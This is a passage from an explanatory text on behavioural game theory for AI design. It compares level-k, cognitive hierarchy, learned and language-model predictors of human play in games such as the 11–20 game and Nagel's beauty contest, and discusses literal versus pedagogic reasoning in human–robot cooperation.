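The table gives the completeness of the other models, all of which include noise and risk aversion. In the middle column, the same settings apply to every game. In the right-hand column, neural networks use the payoffs to set the noise for each game separately.

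| Model | Same settings in every game | Noise set for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 82% | 91% |
| Level-2 | 79% | 87% |
| Level-3 | 79% | 85.5% |
| Level-2 with separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% | 96% |
| Level-3 with separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86.5% | 94% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same addition | 86% | 95% |

Going from level-2 to level-3 never adds more than half a point, while setting the noise separately for each game adds 6.5 to 10 points. When Zhu and colleagues also let the mix of levels vary from game to game, completeness rose only from 96% to 97%. Once a designer has set the depth near two, most of the remaining gain comes from modelling how hard each game is.

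The player's own noise matters most. Letting only that noise vary, with the depth fixed at level 2, gives 94%. The fitted values also suggest that people have a low opinion of their opponents' reasoning. Precision (the λ of the earlier formula) averages 9.3 for players' own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expect from others. The "level-2" player in the best fixed-level model therefore expects her opponent to choose close to randomly, and her own reasoning falls between one step and two.

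In many of these games, however, a deeper model could not have predicted better, because all levels from 2 upwards choose the same action whenever either player has an action that is better whatever the other does. Zhu and colleagues also left out every game without an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, and in those games the predicted action keeps changing as levels are added. They kept games with two such equilibria, where the prediction can also keep alternating, so their data could still have revealed some deeper reasoning. Their result is good evidence for stopping near level 2 in games with two actions a side, but weaker evidence for games like the 11–20 game, where nearly every level has its own action.

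### Measuring how hard a game is

A neural network can set the noise for a game without giving any indication of why people find that game hard. To get an explanation, Zhu and colleagues listed 18 features that anyone can compute from the payoffs. They then used LASSO regression, a method that drops features which add little to a prediction, to predict the noise the network had assigned. Seven features survived. With each one put on a common scale and the constant left out, the complexity index is

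0.85 × inequality − 0.80 × shared best outcome + 0.40 × payoff variance + 0.38 × steps to settle + 0.30 × highest own payoff + 0.28 × dissimilarity − 0.09 × asymmetry

Inequality is the player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's. Shared best outcome indicates whether some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs. Such a game is easy because both can aim for that outcome. Steps to settle is the number of best replies before the choice stops changing, up to a limit of three. Payoff variance measures how widely the player's own payoffs vary within each action, and asymmetry measures how differently the two players fare when they make matching choices.

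Dissimilarity measures the trade-off between the two actions. It is half the gap between their payoffs if the opponent picks C, plus half the gap if he picks D, minus the gap between their average payoffs. In the game above that is 8.5 + 7.5 − 1 = 15, which is high because B is much better against C and A is much better against D. If one action were better in both cases, the dissimilarity would be 0.

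If the index measures difficulty, people should take longer over games that score high on it, and they did, with a correlation of 0.21. Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, who also rated how certain they were that each choice was their best one. The index correlated with both the time people took (0.23) and their uncertainty (0.24). In the more complex games, people's choices also depended less on which action had the higher expected payoff.

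All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, and the seven features together account for only a third of the variation in the noise the network assigned. The index can help a designer find situations where people are likely to be erratic, but it is a poor substitute for the network. The full models carried over to the 500 new games, where Zhu and colleagues report an R² of 0.81 for level-2 with the same settings in every game, 0.89 for level-2 with noise set for each game, and 0.91 when the levels vary too. But the same generator produced the new games and the old ones, and the stakes were again tiny, at one cent a point.

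### Telling a language model how deeply to reason

A network that takes eight payoffs can't be used on a game with three actions, or on one whose rules are given only in words. Language models can read any rules, but on their own they don't necessarily play like people. When Manning and Horton gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the basic 11–20 game 1,000 times without further instructions, it asked for 19 in 87% of cases, while 12% of the Tel Aviv students had done so.

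Manning and Horton therefore wrote ten short descriptions of a player. Most named a range of levels, for example someone who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4o played the game 100 times under each description, first reasoning through a few scenarios and then choosing. A computer search found the mixture of descriptions whose combined requests came closest to the students' requests:

| Description | Weight |
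|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 47% |
| Varies between levels 0 to 5 | 34% |
| Picks at random among lower numbers | 11% |
| Level-0, taking the most guaranteed money | 6.5% |
| Varies between levels 0 to 4 | 1% |
| The five others | 0% |

The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)), where P(a) is the share of people who choose action a and Q(a) is the share the model predicts. It is 0 when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to something people often do. The mixture reduced the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3.

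Fitting the original data well is weak evidence that a model will predict behaviour in a new game. Manning and Horton show this with another set of ten descriptions, each telling the model always to pick a particular number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these descriptions reproduce the students' requests perfectly. But they produce the same requests in the cycle and costless versions, where real students shifted towards higher numbers, and they predicted those versions worse than GPT-4o with no instructions. Holding back some of the data, as is usual, would not have caught the problem, because the held-back students would have been playing the same game.

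The level-k mixture passed this test. Without refitting, it cut the divergence from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version and from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version. Descriptions unrelated to strategy had already failed on the basic game. When Manning and Horton gave the search a list of 20 historical figures, it put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and still fitted that game badly.

They next tried four new games, in which 955 people recruited online chose numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The mixture's divergence was 53% to 73% below that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new players better than the Tel Aviv data did. The most common choice in the basic 1–10 game was 8, whereas the students' results would have suggested 7, and choices were more evenly spread. So a designer with data from different people playing nearly the same game can't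 simply reuse the percentages.

### A test on 1,500 games

Four games chosen by the researchers might happen to suit the method, so Manning and Horton defined a family of games before testing any more. In each game, two players pick a number from a range and receive points that depend on it, plus a possible bonus. The games vary in the range, the points rule, the size of the bonus and the condition for earning it. That condition might be undercutting the other player by three, matching the other's number, or making the two numbers add up to an even total. The combinations make 883,320 games, from which they drew 1,500 at random. They recruited 4,500 people, about three for each game, and analysed 4,249 of them in 1,490 games. They used the mixture they had fitted months earlier.

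They compared the probability that the mixture gave to each person's actual choice with the probability that a rival gave to it. The average is taken over logarithms:

likelihood ratio = exp(average of [ln P_mixture(choice) − ln P_rival(choice)])

A ratio above 1 favours the mixture. To avoid predicted probabilities of 0, Manning and Horton assumed that 20% of players choose at random. They made no such adjustment to the cognitive hierarchy model, in which about 22% of players are already at level 0.

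| Rival | Likelihood ratio in the mixture's favour | Games in which the mixture did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62% |

(The cognitive hierarchy comparison was not in the original plan for the study. Manning and Horton added it after readers suggested it.)

People chose the action the mixture rated most likely 24% of the time, while a blind guess would have been right about 9% of the time. But the mixture gave people's actual choices only 1.22 times as much probability as uniform guessing, which assumes that people choose every number equally often. That lead is smaller than any in the table, so all three rivals there did worse than uniform guessing. The cognitive hierarchy model, for example, gave the actual choices roughly a sixth less probability than uniform guessing did.

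The mixture did find a pattern, so people weren't playing at random. The other models did worse mainly because their predictions were overconfident. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes exact best replies, so it puts most of its probability on one or two numbers and scores badly when people choose others. In the two-action games of Zhu and colleagues, the models that did well all had noisy replies. Manning and Horton did not test a model with noisy replies, or one with a τ fitted to their games, so the ratio of 1.48 doesn't show that a language model predicts people better than a well-fitted formula.

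Since the 1,500 games are a random sample, the comparison holds for the whole family of 883,320, but not for games outside it. Designers can copy this way of testing. The uncertainty in the average depends on

(variation between games + variation within games / people per game) / number of games

Testing more games reduces all of the uncertainty in predicting how people will play an untested game, while testing more people per game reduces only part of it. With 300 players, it is better to test 100 games with three people each than three games with 100 people each.

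### Choosing a predictor

A model that assumes a fixed level of reasoning, plus noise, needs the least information. The designer has to know the payoffs, assume how level-0 players behave and borrow a noise setting from similar games. This is the sensible place to start when there is no human data for the game, and a reasonable default is to model people as level-2 players who expect their opponent to reason poorly. The designer can then work out the AI's best action against people at levels 1, 2 and 3. If the best action is the same for all three, predicting people's level more accurately would not change what the AI does.

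If the best action differs by level, the designer needs a mixture model, which gives each level a weight equal to the share of people at that level. The designer has to estimate the weights from real choices, preferably made in a closely related game by people like the AI's future users. The designer should then test the mixture on a second game with different rules, because it can fit one game for the wrong reasons.

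For a situation described in words, or one whose rules keep changing, the mixture can be written as instructions to a language model. The weights then depend on the model as well as the people. Manning and Horton fitted their weights to GPT-4o, and a newer model may respond differently to the same ten descriptions, so the weights need to be fitted and checked again whenever the model changes. A model's training data may also include well-known games, which makes success on those games less informative than success on new ones.

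A learned predictor is worth training when the AI will face one format repeatedly with different payoffs, because it can pick up regularities in that format that no theory of levels contains. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,900 games with about 39 decisions each. Outside the format the predictor may not run at all, and Manning and Horton point out that even one new bonus rule would mean training it again. Zhu and colleagues add that payoffs and intentions outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, which leaves the network without clear numerical inputs.

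All of these methods predict how people play a game the first time, without feedback. Guesses in Nagel's beauty contest fell quickly over four rounds, so a prediction for the first round can be badly wrong by the third. By then, an AI would do better to learn from what its partner has done.

Before relying on any predictor, the designer should test whether it beats uniform guessing on a random sample of the situations the AI will face. If it doesn't, the AI should not rely heavily on a guess about how many levels people reason, and an action that does tolerably well against all their likely choices is safer than the best reply to one of them.

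## Choosing a depth when the AI competes with people

An AI that competes with people doesn't need a fixed level. It needs a prediction of how often people will choose each action, and the best reply to that prediction. If q(s) is the share of people expected to choose s, and u(a, s) is what the AI earns from action a when the other side chooses s, the AI should pick the action a with the highest

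Σ q(s) · u(a, s)

The AI does this calculation once. Repeating it would mean replying to opponents who had already worked out the AI's reply, which helps only if enough of them have done so. The action chosen by the single calculation may belong to level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the game and the people playing it.

### One guess against Nagel's players

In the first round of Nagel's beauty contest at p = 2/3, the average guess was 36.73, so an AI competing in it would have had to guess close to 24.5 to win.

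| Player | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Level-1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| Level-2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| Level-3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

Level-1 and level-3 play both do worse than level-2, by about the same amount. Equilibrium play does almost as badly as level-0.

Level-2 is closest here because of who was playing. Alekseenko and colleagues report that in contests with 18 players, students averaged 29 and people attending academic conferences on decision-making averaged 19. With p = 2/3, the winning numbers for those averages are 19.3 and 12.7. Level-2 is still closest to the students' winning number, but level-3 is closest to the conference audience's, which a level-2 guess would miss by 9.6.

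Only the closest guess wins the prize, so a guess that is slightly off can lose. About a quarter of Nagel's players wrote numbers from 20 to 25, which would be four people in a group of 16. An AI that wrote 22.2 would lose to any of them who wrote 23 or 24. It would do better to write 24.0, which is the exact target when the average includes its own number.

Chance limits how much a better estimate of depth can help. If one of those 16 people writes 100 instead of 37, the winning number rises by about 2.5, which is more than the error in the level-2 guess.

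### A population with mixed depths

When no average is available, the AI can compute one from a model of the population. Take the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 and p = 2/3. The Poisson formula puts 22.3% of players at step 0, 33.5% at step 1 and 25.1% at step 2. A step-3 player rescales these shares to 28%, 41% and 31%, so the average she expects is

0.28 × 50 + 0.41 × 33.3 + 0.31 × 26.7 ≈ 35.9

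and she guesses two thirds of it, or 23.9. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Guess | Distance from 22.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | 50 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 50 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 40 | 26.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 35.9 | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 34.3 | 22.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 33.7 | 22.5 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each guess by its share and adding up gives an average of about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3.

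Each step in this table brings the guess closer to the winning number without overshooting it. By contrast, a level-3 player in the level-k model writes 14.8 and misses by 7.5, and a level-4 player writes 9.9 and misses by 12.5. An AI can therefore safely take many steps if at each one it responds to a realistic mixture of players, but it goes wrong if it assumes each time that everybody else is exactly one step behind.

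A moderate error in τ does limited damage. The AI would guess 25.2 with τ = 1 and 19.9 with τ = 2. The winning number among Nagel's real players was 24.5, so the guesses for τ = 1, 1.5 and 2 miss by 0.7, 2.2 and 4.6. The largest of these errors is about half that of a level-1 or level-3 guess.

### Every request in the 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, the AI can calculate what each request would have earned against Arad and Rubinstein's students. On average, a request r earns r shekels plus 20 times the share of students who asked for r + 1. For example, 30% of students in the basic game asked for 18, so a request of 17 earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels. In the cycle version, a request of 20 also earns the 20-shekel bonus against the 1% who asked for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 earns 17 shekels before any bonus.

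| Request | Level | Basic game | Cycle version | Costless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| 18 | 2 | 20.4 | **27.4** | **25.0** |
| 17 | 3 | **23.0** | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| 14 | 6 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 | 7 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 11 | 9 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 17.8 |

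The best request is 17 in the basic game and 18 in the other two, so a small change in the rules lowers the best depth from three to two. In the basic game, 17 was also the most common request, made by a third of the students. An AI that automatically undercut the most common request by one would ask for 16 and earn slightly less than if it asked for 17.

Playing the equilibrium probabilities in the basic game would have earned 20.3 shekels on average. That is barely more than the 20 shekels guaranteed by requesting 20, and 2.7 less than the best request would have earned.

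Reasoning too deeply can lose a player much more than stopping too early. In the basic game, stopping too early loses at most 3 shekels, because asking for 20 guarantees 20. Going one level too deep loses only 0.6, but going two levels too deep loses 6.8, and asking for 11 loses 12. In the cycle version, an error of one level in either direction loses about 6 shekels, but for larger errors, going too deep is again much worse. A player who doesn't know which version people will treat the game as should lean towards 18. Asking for 18 when 17 is best loses 2.6 shekels, while asking for 17 when 18 is best loses 6.0 in the cycle version and 3.8 in the costless one.

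We can't reliably tell from the data whether 17 or 16 is the better request in the basic game. Asking for 16 instead of 17 gives up one certain shekel for a different chance of winning 20, so 16 is better if the share of people asking for 17 exceeds the share asking for 18 by more than 5 percentage points. The observed gap is about 2 points, with a standard error of about 7.6 in a sample of 108, so 16 could easily have been the better request in another class of similar students. The evidence that 17 is better than 18 is stronger, because the gap between the shares asking for 18 and 19 is 18 points, with a standard error of about 6.

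Shallow play is more attractive against erratic opponents. If people chose all ten requests equally often, the AI should ask for 19, which would earn 21 shekels on average. The online players in Manning and Horton's 1–10 version came closer to choosing evenly than the students did. That version also favors shallow play because its bonus is only 10 points. Going one lower is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning the bonus by more than 10 percentage points, twice the increase needed in Tel Aviv.

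### When one action is best against everybody

In some games the AI can skip predicting what its opponent will do, because one action is weakly dominant. Such an action is never worse than any other, whatever the opponent does, and is sometimes better. In the two-player beauty contest, choosing 0 is weakly dominant.

For the proof, call the two guesses x and y, with x the lower one. The target is p · (x + y)/2, which is below the halfway point between the guesses, (x + y)/2, because p is less than 1. So x is closer to the target and wins. Nobody can guess less than 0, so 0 always wins or ties.

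In the two-player experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, students averaged 36 and the conference audience averaged 22. 10% of the students and 37% of the audience wrote 0. An AI that wrote 0 would have beaten everyone who didn't and split the prize with those who did, winning an average of 95% of the prize against the students and about 81% against the audience. No other number could have done better against either group, so knowing the opponents' depth of reasoning would not have helped.

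With more players, 0 is no longer dominant, as Nagel's contest shows. The designer therefore has to check for a dominant action in the exact game the AI will play, with the same number of players.

### Safety and profit in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one side loses whatever the other wins. Equilibrium play is especially attractive here because it guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average, even against someone who knows her strategy.

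A player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against a weak opponent. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes programming competitions in which the random strategy finished only average because it didn't profit from weak entries as other programs did. The 2000 champion looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

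Suppose a person plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An AI that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, a gain of 0.25 per round. But if the person notices and switches to scissors, the AI loses 1 per round. If c is the chance that the person has caught on, the AI's average gain from playing paper is

0.25 · (1 − c) − c

This is positive as long as c is below 20%. The AI can also play paper in only some rounds and randomize in the others. If it plays paper in a fifth of the rounds, it gains 0.05 per round from the unsuspecting person and can lose at most 0.2 per round to one who has figured out what it is doing. How often it should play paper depends on how confident it is in its prediction and how large a loss its operator can accept.

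Equilibrium play has no such guarantee outside zero-sum games. In the 11–20 game, the equilibrium probabilities earn only 16.75 shekels on average against someone who always asks for 11, since nobody can undercut 11. The safe action is to ask for 20, which guarantees 20 shekels. Before choosing equilibrium play for safety, a designer should check that it is safe in the game in question.

### Falling returns to higher orders

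De Weerd and colleagues used simulated agents to study how much it helps to reason one step further than an opponent who is also learning. Researchers in this area call depth "theory-of-mind order", and an agent of order k assumes that its opponent is of order k − 1. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to keep doing what she has done so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if she has been playing paper, it plays scissors. A first-order agent that has been playing paper therefore expects its opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock.

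A higher-order agent can also reason at every order below its own. It tracks how well each order has predicted the opponent and gives more weight to the ones that have been right. For example, a second-order agent that finds its opponent behaving like a zero-order player can start playing like a first-order agent. An agent's learning speed, a number from 0 to 1, determines how strongly the latest round changes its beliefs.

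The agents played four zero-sum games. Three were ordinary rock–paper–scissors and two five-move variants of it. Each move beats one other move in the first variant and two in the second. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one per round, and the higher bid wins. Each token can be used only once, so players have to plan ahead. An agent met the same opponent 20 times in a row in the rock–paper–scissors games and 50 times in Limited Bidding.

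First-order agents mostly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents beat first-order agents by a slightly smaller margin. Beyond the second order, the gains nearly vanished. In rock–paper–scissors, a third-order agent beat a second-order agent by a small margin and could lose to a second-order agent that learned slowly. A fourth-order agent beat a third-order agent only if it learned faster. In Limited Bidding, the fourth order gave no advantage.

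The third order might have added little because rock–paper–scissors has only three moves, which allow only three different predictions. De Weerd and colleagues tested this with five-move variants, and the third order still added little. They attribute this to how the second-order agent reacts to losing. When a third-order agent starts to beat it, all its predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and drifts back to zero-order play. The third-order agent adjusts by playing as a first-order agent. The second-order agent can recognize this behaviour, and its confidence returns. These repeated changes make the second-order agent hard for the third-order agent to model.

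Modelling opponents also helped less when they were harder to predict. In the variant where two moves beat any given move, an opponent may be indifferent between them, so the agent can no longer work out exactly what she will do by modelling her reasoning. In additional simulations of ordinary rock–paper–scissors, an agent gained more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from modelling her mind. Modelling brought a further benefit in Limited Bidding, where players have to plan ahead.

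These agents played each other, not people, so the results are better evidence of the logic of the games than of how much an AI would win from a human. Still, they suggest that a designer should build a good second-order agent that can drop to lower orders before building a fourth-order one. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found the same diminishing returns beyond the second order when agents trade.

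### Which depths survive in the long run

Economists have modeled populations in which successful types multiply, and in most of these models shallow reasoners survive. This suggests that deeper reasoning is not always an advantage.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models a population that plays the same game repeatedly. "Dumb" players always choose one fixed action, while smart players reason to different depths about what less smart players will do. Each type grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average. Stahl finds that if smartness has any upper limit, smart players never drive out the dumb ones, because a player born with the right action earns as much as one who works it out. If smartness also reduces a player's payoff, and does so more at greater depths, only types up to some finite depth survive.

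A fixed game favours the dumb players, since their one action can stay right forever. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studies types from the cognitive hierarchy model, who have to reason afresh about unfamiliar games. Thinking is free in his model, which should favour depth. The outcome depends on the kind of game:

- In games where players gain by matching each other, all types from step 1 upwards make the same choice and earn the same, so any mixture of them can persist.
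- In two-action games where it pays to do the opposite of the majority, several types survive side by side.
- In games where each player wants to be slightly more cunning than the other, only the deepest types survive, provided that players can't see each other's type.

The Traveler's Dilemma is an example of the last kind. Two players each name an amount from 2 to 200, and both receive the lower amount. If the amounts differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Each player does better by naming slightly less than the other than by matching them, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

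If deeper players can recognize shallower ones, the shallow types come back even in this game. A step-1 player names 196, the best reply to a random number. A step-2 player who recognizes a step-1 opponent names 195 and receives 197, while the opponent receives 193. But when two step-2 players recognize each other, Mohlin assumes that they play the equilibrium, and each receives 2. A deeper player earns more than any shallower player he meets, but he does badly when most of the population is as deep as he is. Operators of competing AIs might face a similar problem if their systems recognize each other and reason all the way to the equilibrium.

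Mohlin also constructs a game in which players who choose at random can make up 79% of the population in the long run. These are a player's payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Plays B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Against random opponents, B earns the most, 2.67 on average. But two players who both choose B get nothing, while a random player who meets a B player gets 1.67. B players therefore do better than random players only when B is rare. The two groups earn the same when 21% of players choose B and 79% play at random.

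Deeper players in the cognitive hierarchy model can get stuck in this position because they overlook anyone who reasons as far as they do. They assume that almost everyone chooses at random, so they keep choosing B. A player who replied to the actual mixture would choose C and earn 2.47 instead of 2.11. An AI would make the same mistake if a fifth of its opponents were AIs with the same predictor and it predicted only the people. It has to include those AIs in the distribution it replies to.

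The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses level-k types and again finds that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. Reasoning about others has a clearer advantage in models where the games vary. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) compare players who learn each game by repetition with players who work out what their opponents want, and argue that working this out is an advantage when new games keep appearing. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports a similar advantage in simulated tournaments, where fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat did very poorly once the games varied. Both results support having some model of other people, but neither is evidence that the model should be many levels deep.

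### When people learn, and when they learn about the AI

In the session of Nagel's contest where the median guess fell from 35 to 17, 9 and 3, the winning numbers were roughly two thirds of those medians: 23, 11, 6 and 2. A level-2 guess of 22.2 would have been excellent in the first round but far too high in later ones, while a guess of 0 would have come closer to the winning number each round. Guessing two thirds of the previous round's median would also have been too high. After the first round, that guess would have been 23, but the second round's winning number was about 11.

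Evans and Prokopenko found that experience can also reverse the ranking of Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model. They fitted several models to data from a market entry game, in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room. The experiment ran in five blocks of rounds, and they measured each model's error on data left out of the fitting.

| Prediction error | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
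|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.24 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The cognitive hierarchy model predicted better than Nash equilibrium in the first block and worse in every later one. Quantal response equilibrium, which assumes noisy replies, predicted better than both in every block. For the beauty contest, Evans and Prokopenko used one-shot data from six groups, including newspaper readers and game theorists, and Nash equilibrium predicted worst in all six. A designer who expects experienced players in a familiar, repeated game therefore has good reason to start from equilibrium, preferably with noise, but a designer who expects newcomers does not.

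People also learn from experience how the AI plays. An AI that always asks for 17 in the basic 11–20 game earns 23 shekels on average against students who know nothing about it. Once they know its strategy, they can ask for 16 and collect 36 shekels each, leaving the AI with 17. De Weerd and colleagues note that always choosing the best reply makes an agent predictable, and suggest choosing each action with a probability that depends on its expected payoff.

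Randomizing can sacrifice very little when two actions are nearly equally good. If the AI asks for 17 half the time and 16 half the time, it earns an average of 22.7 shekels against the original students, only 0.3 less than with the best single request. The best response for someone who knows about the mixture is to ask for 16, which earns an average of 26 shekels, compared with 36 if the AI always asked for 17. But if everyone asked for 16, the AI would never earn the bonus. Randomizing gives the AI more time before people adapt and reduces the reward for studying it, but the AI has to revise its prediction once people start to change their requests.

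## Choosing a depth when both sides want the same thing

A person's mistakes help the AI in a zero-sum game but hurt both of them when they share a payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, it makes the move that leads to 8 points if the person replies well, but both get 1 if the person replies badly. An AI that works with people therefore can't protect itself by assuming that they will play well.

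### Inferring a goal that only the person knows

Often the AI doesn't know what the person wants and has to work it out from what she does. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and the standard methods assume that she acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the problem into a game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates them as it watches her. She earns more reward if the robot knows her goal, so she has a reason to teach it.

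Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a simple example. A robot watches a person walk to her destination and has to work out whether the grass is off limits. It already knows the pavement is allowed. A literal person only pursues her goal, so if the grass is allowed too, she is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic person also wants to show the robot the rules, so she always takes the grass if it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both kinds of person take the pavement.

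A literal robot assumes that the person is literal. Suppose it starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the grass is off limits is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic too, and the same walk makes it certain, because she would otherwise have crossed the grass. If she is literal, that certainty is unjustified. If she is pedagogic and the robot is literal, the robot learns less than she was trying to show it.

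The literal person is the level-0 player, since she doesn't reason about the robot. The literal robot replies to her at level 1, the pedagogic person replies to the literal robot at level 2, and the pedagogic robot replies to the pedagogic person at level 3.

### The case for a deeper robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why people would teach the robot. Suppose a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, so a literal person makes two of them, worth 1.02 to her. A literal robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. One of each is her best choice when θ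 is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone gives them a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 500 randomly drawn goals, where the robot learned more about the goal from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

If people teach robots what they want, a robot should benefit from expecting them to. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) tested this in a simulated kitchen in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. In one case, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. Someone teaching the robot that she wanted salad would have added spinach, so a robot that expects teaching (called "pragmatic" in the paper) switches to soup. A literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, sees the same actions but never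 infers that she wants soup.

With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person and literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person and pedagogic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Here β is the person's precision, like λ in the earlier formula for noisy replies. The advantage is large unless she acts almost at random. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in another simulated cooking task. But both partners change at once in the table, so we can't tell from it how a pedagogic robot would do with a literal person.

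### Two ways to be wrong about a partner

Milli and Dragan compare all four pairings. They write H0 and H1 for the literal and the pedagogic person, R0 and R1 for the literal and the pedagogic robot, and U(H, R) for the payoff that the pair shares. In any game with a shared payoff,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best reply to H1.
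- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best reply to H0.

A robot that expects too much depth from a literal person therefore never does better than one that expects too little from a pedagogic person. In that sense, assuming too much depth is at least as bad as assuming too little.

Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to prefer literal robots, but the ranking alone doesn't justify that preference, because it compares two robots with different people. A designer needs to know how the two robots do with the same person. Suppose that in the grass example the pair earns 1 for a correct guess at the rule and 0 for a wrong one, and that the robot can instead ask, for a smaller but certain payoff. When the person takes the pavement, the literal robot is only two-thirds sure of the rule, so it asks, while the pedagogic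 robot never asks.

| Pair | Asking pays 0.9 | Asking pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 0.925 | 0.775 |
| Literal person, pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both columns follow the ranking, but they lead to different choices. If asking is worth 0.9, treating a literal person as pedagogic loses 0.175, and treating a pedagogic person as literal loses 0.05. The literal robot is then better unless more than 78% of people are pedagogic. If asking is worth 0.7, those losses are 0.025 and 0.15, and the pedagogic robot is better if more than 14% of people are pedagogic. A designer therefore has to estimate both losses and the share of people who are pedagogic.

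The proof also assumes that the robot gives the best reply to the kind of person it expects, which requires an accurate model of how such people behave. The person's teaching can be clumsy, but it must not leave her worse off with the literal robot than if she hadn't tried to teach. And the two kinds of people must be exactly one level apart (k and k + 1), so the ranking doesn't cover a robot that misjudges someone by several levels.

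The lowest-ranked pair is the only one whose partners are more than one reply apart. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found something similar among language-model agents. Pairs one order apart coordinated, while pairs of equal order or two orders apart mostly failed.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected online from 60 people. Each person moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robot had to tell apart eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points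 as well.

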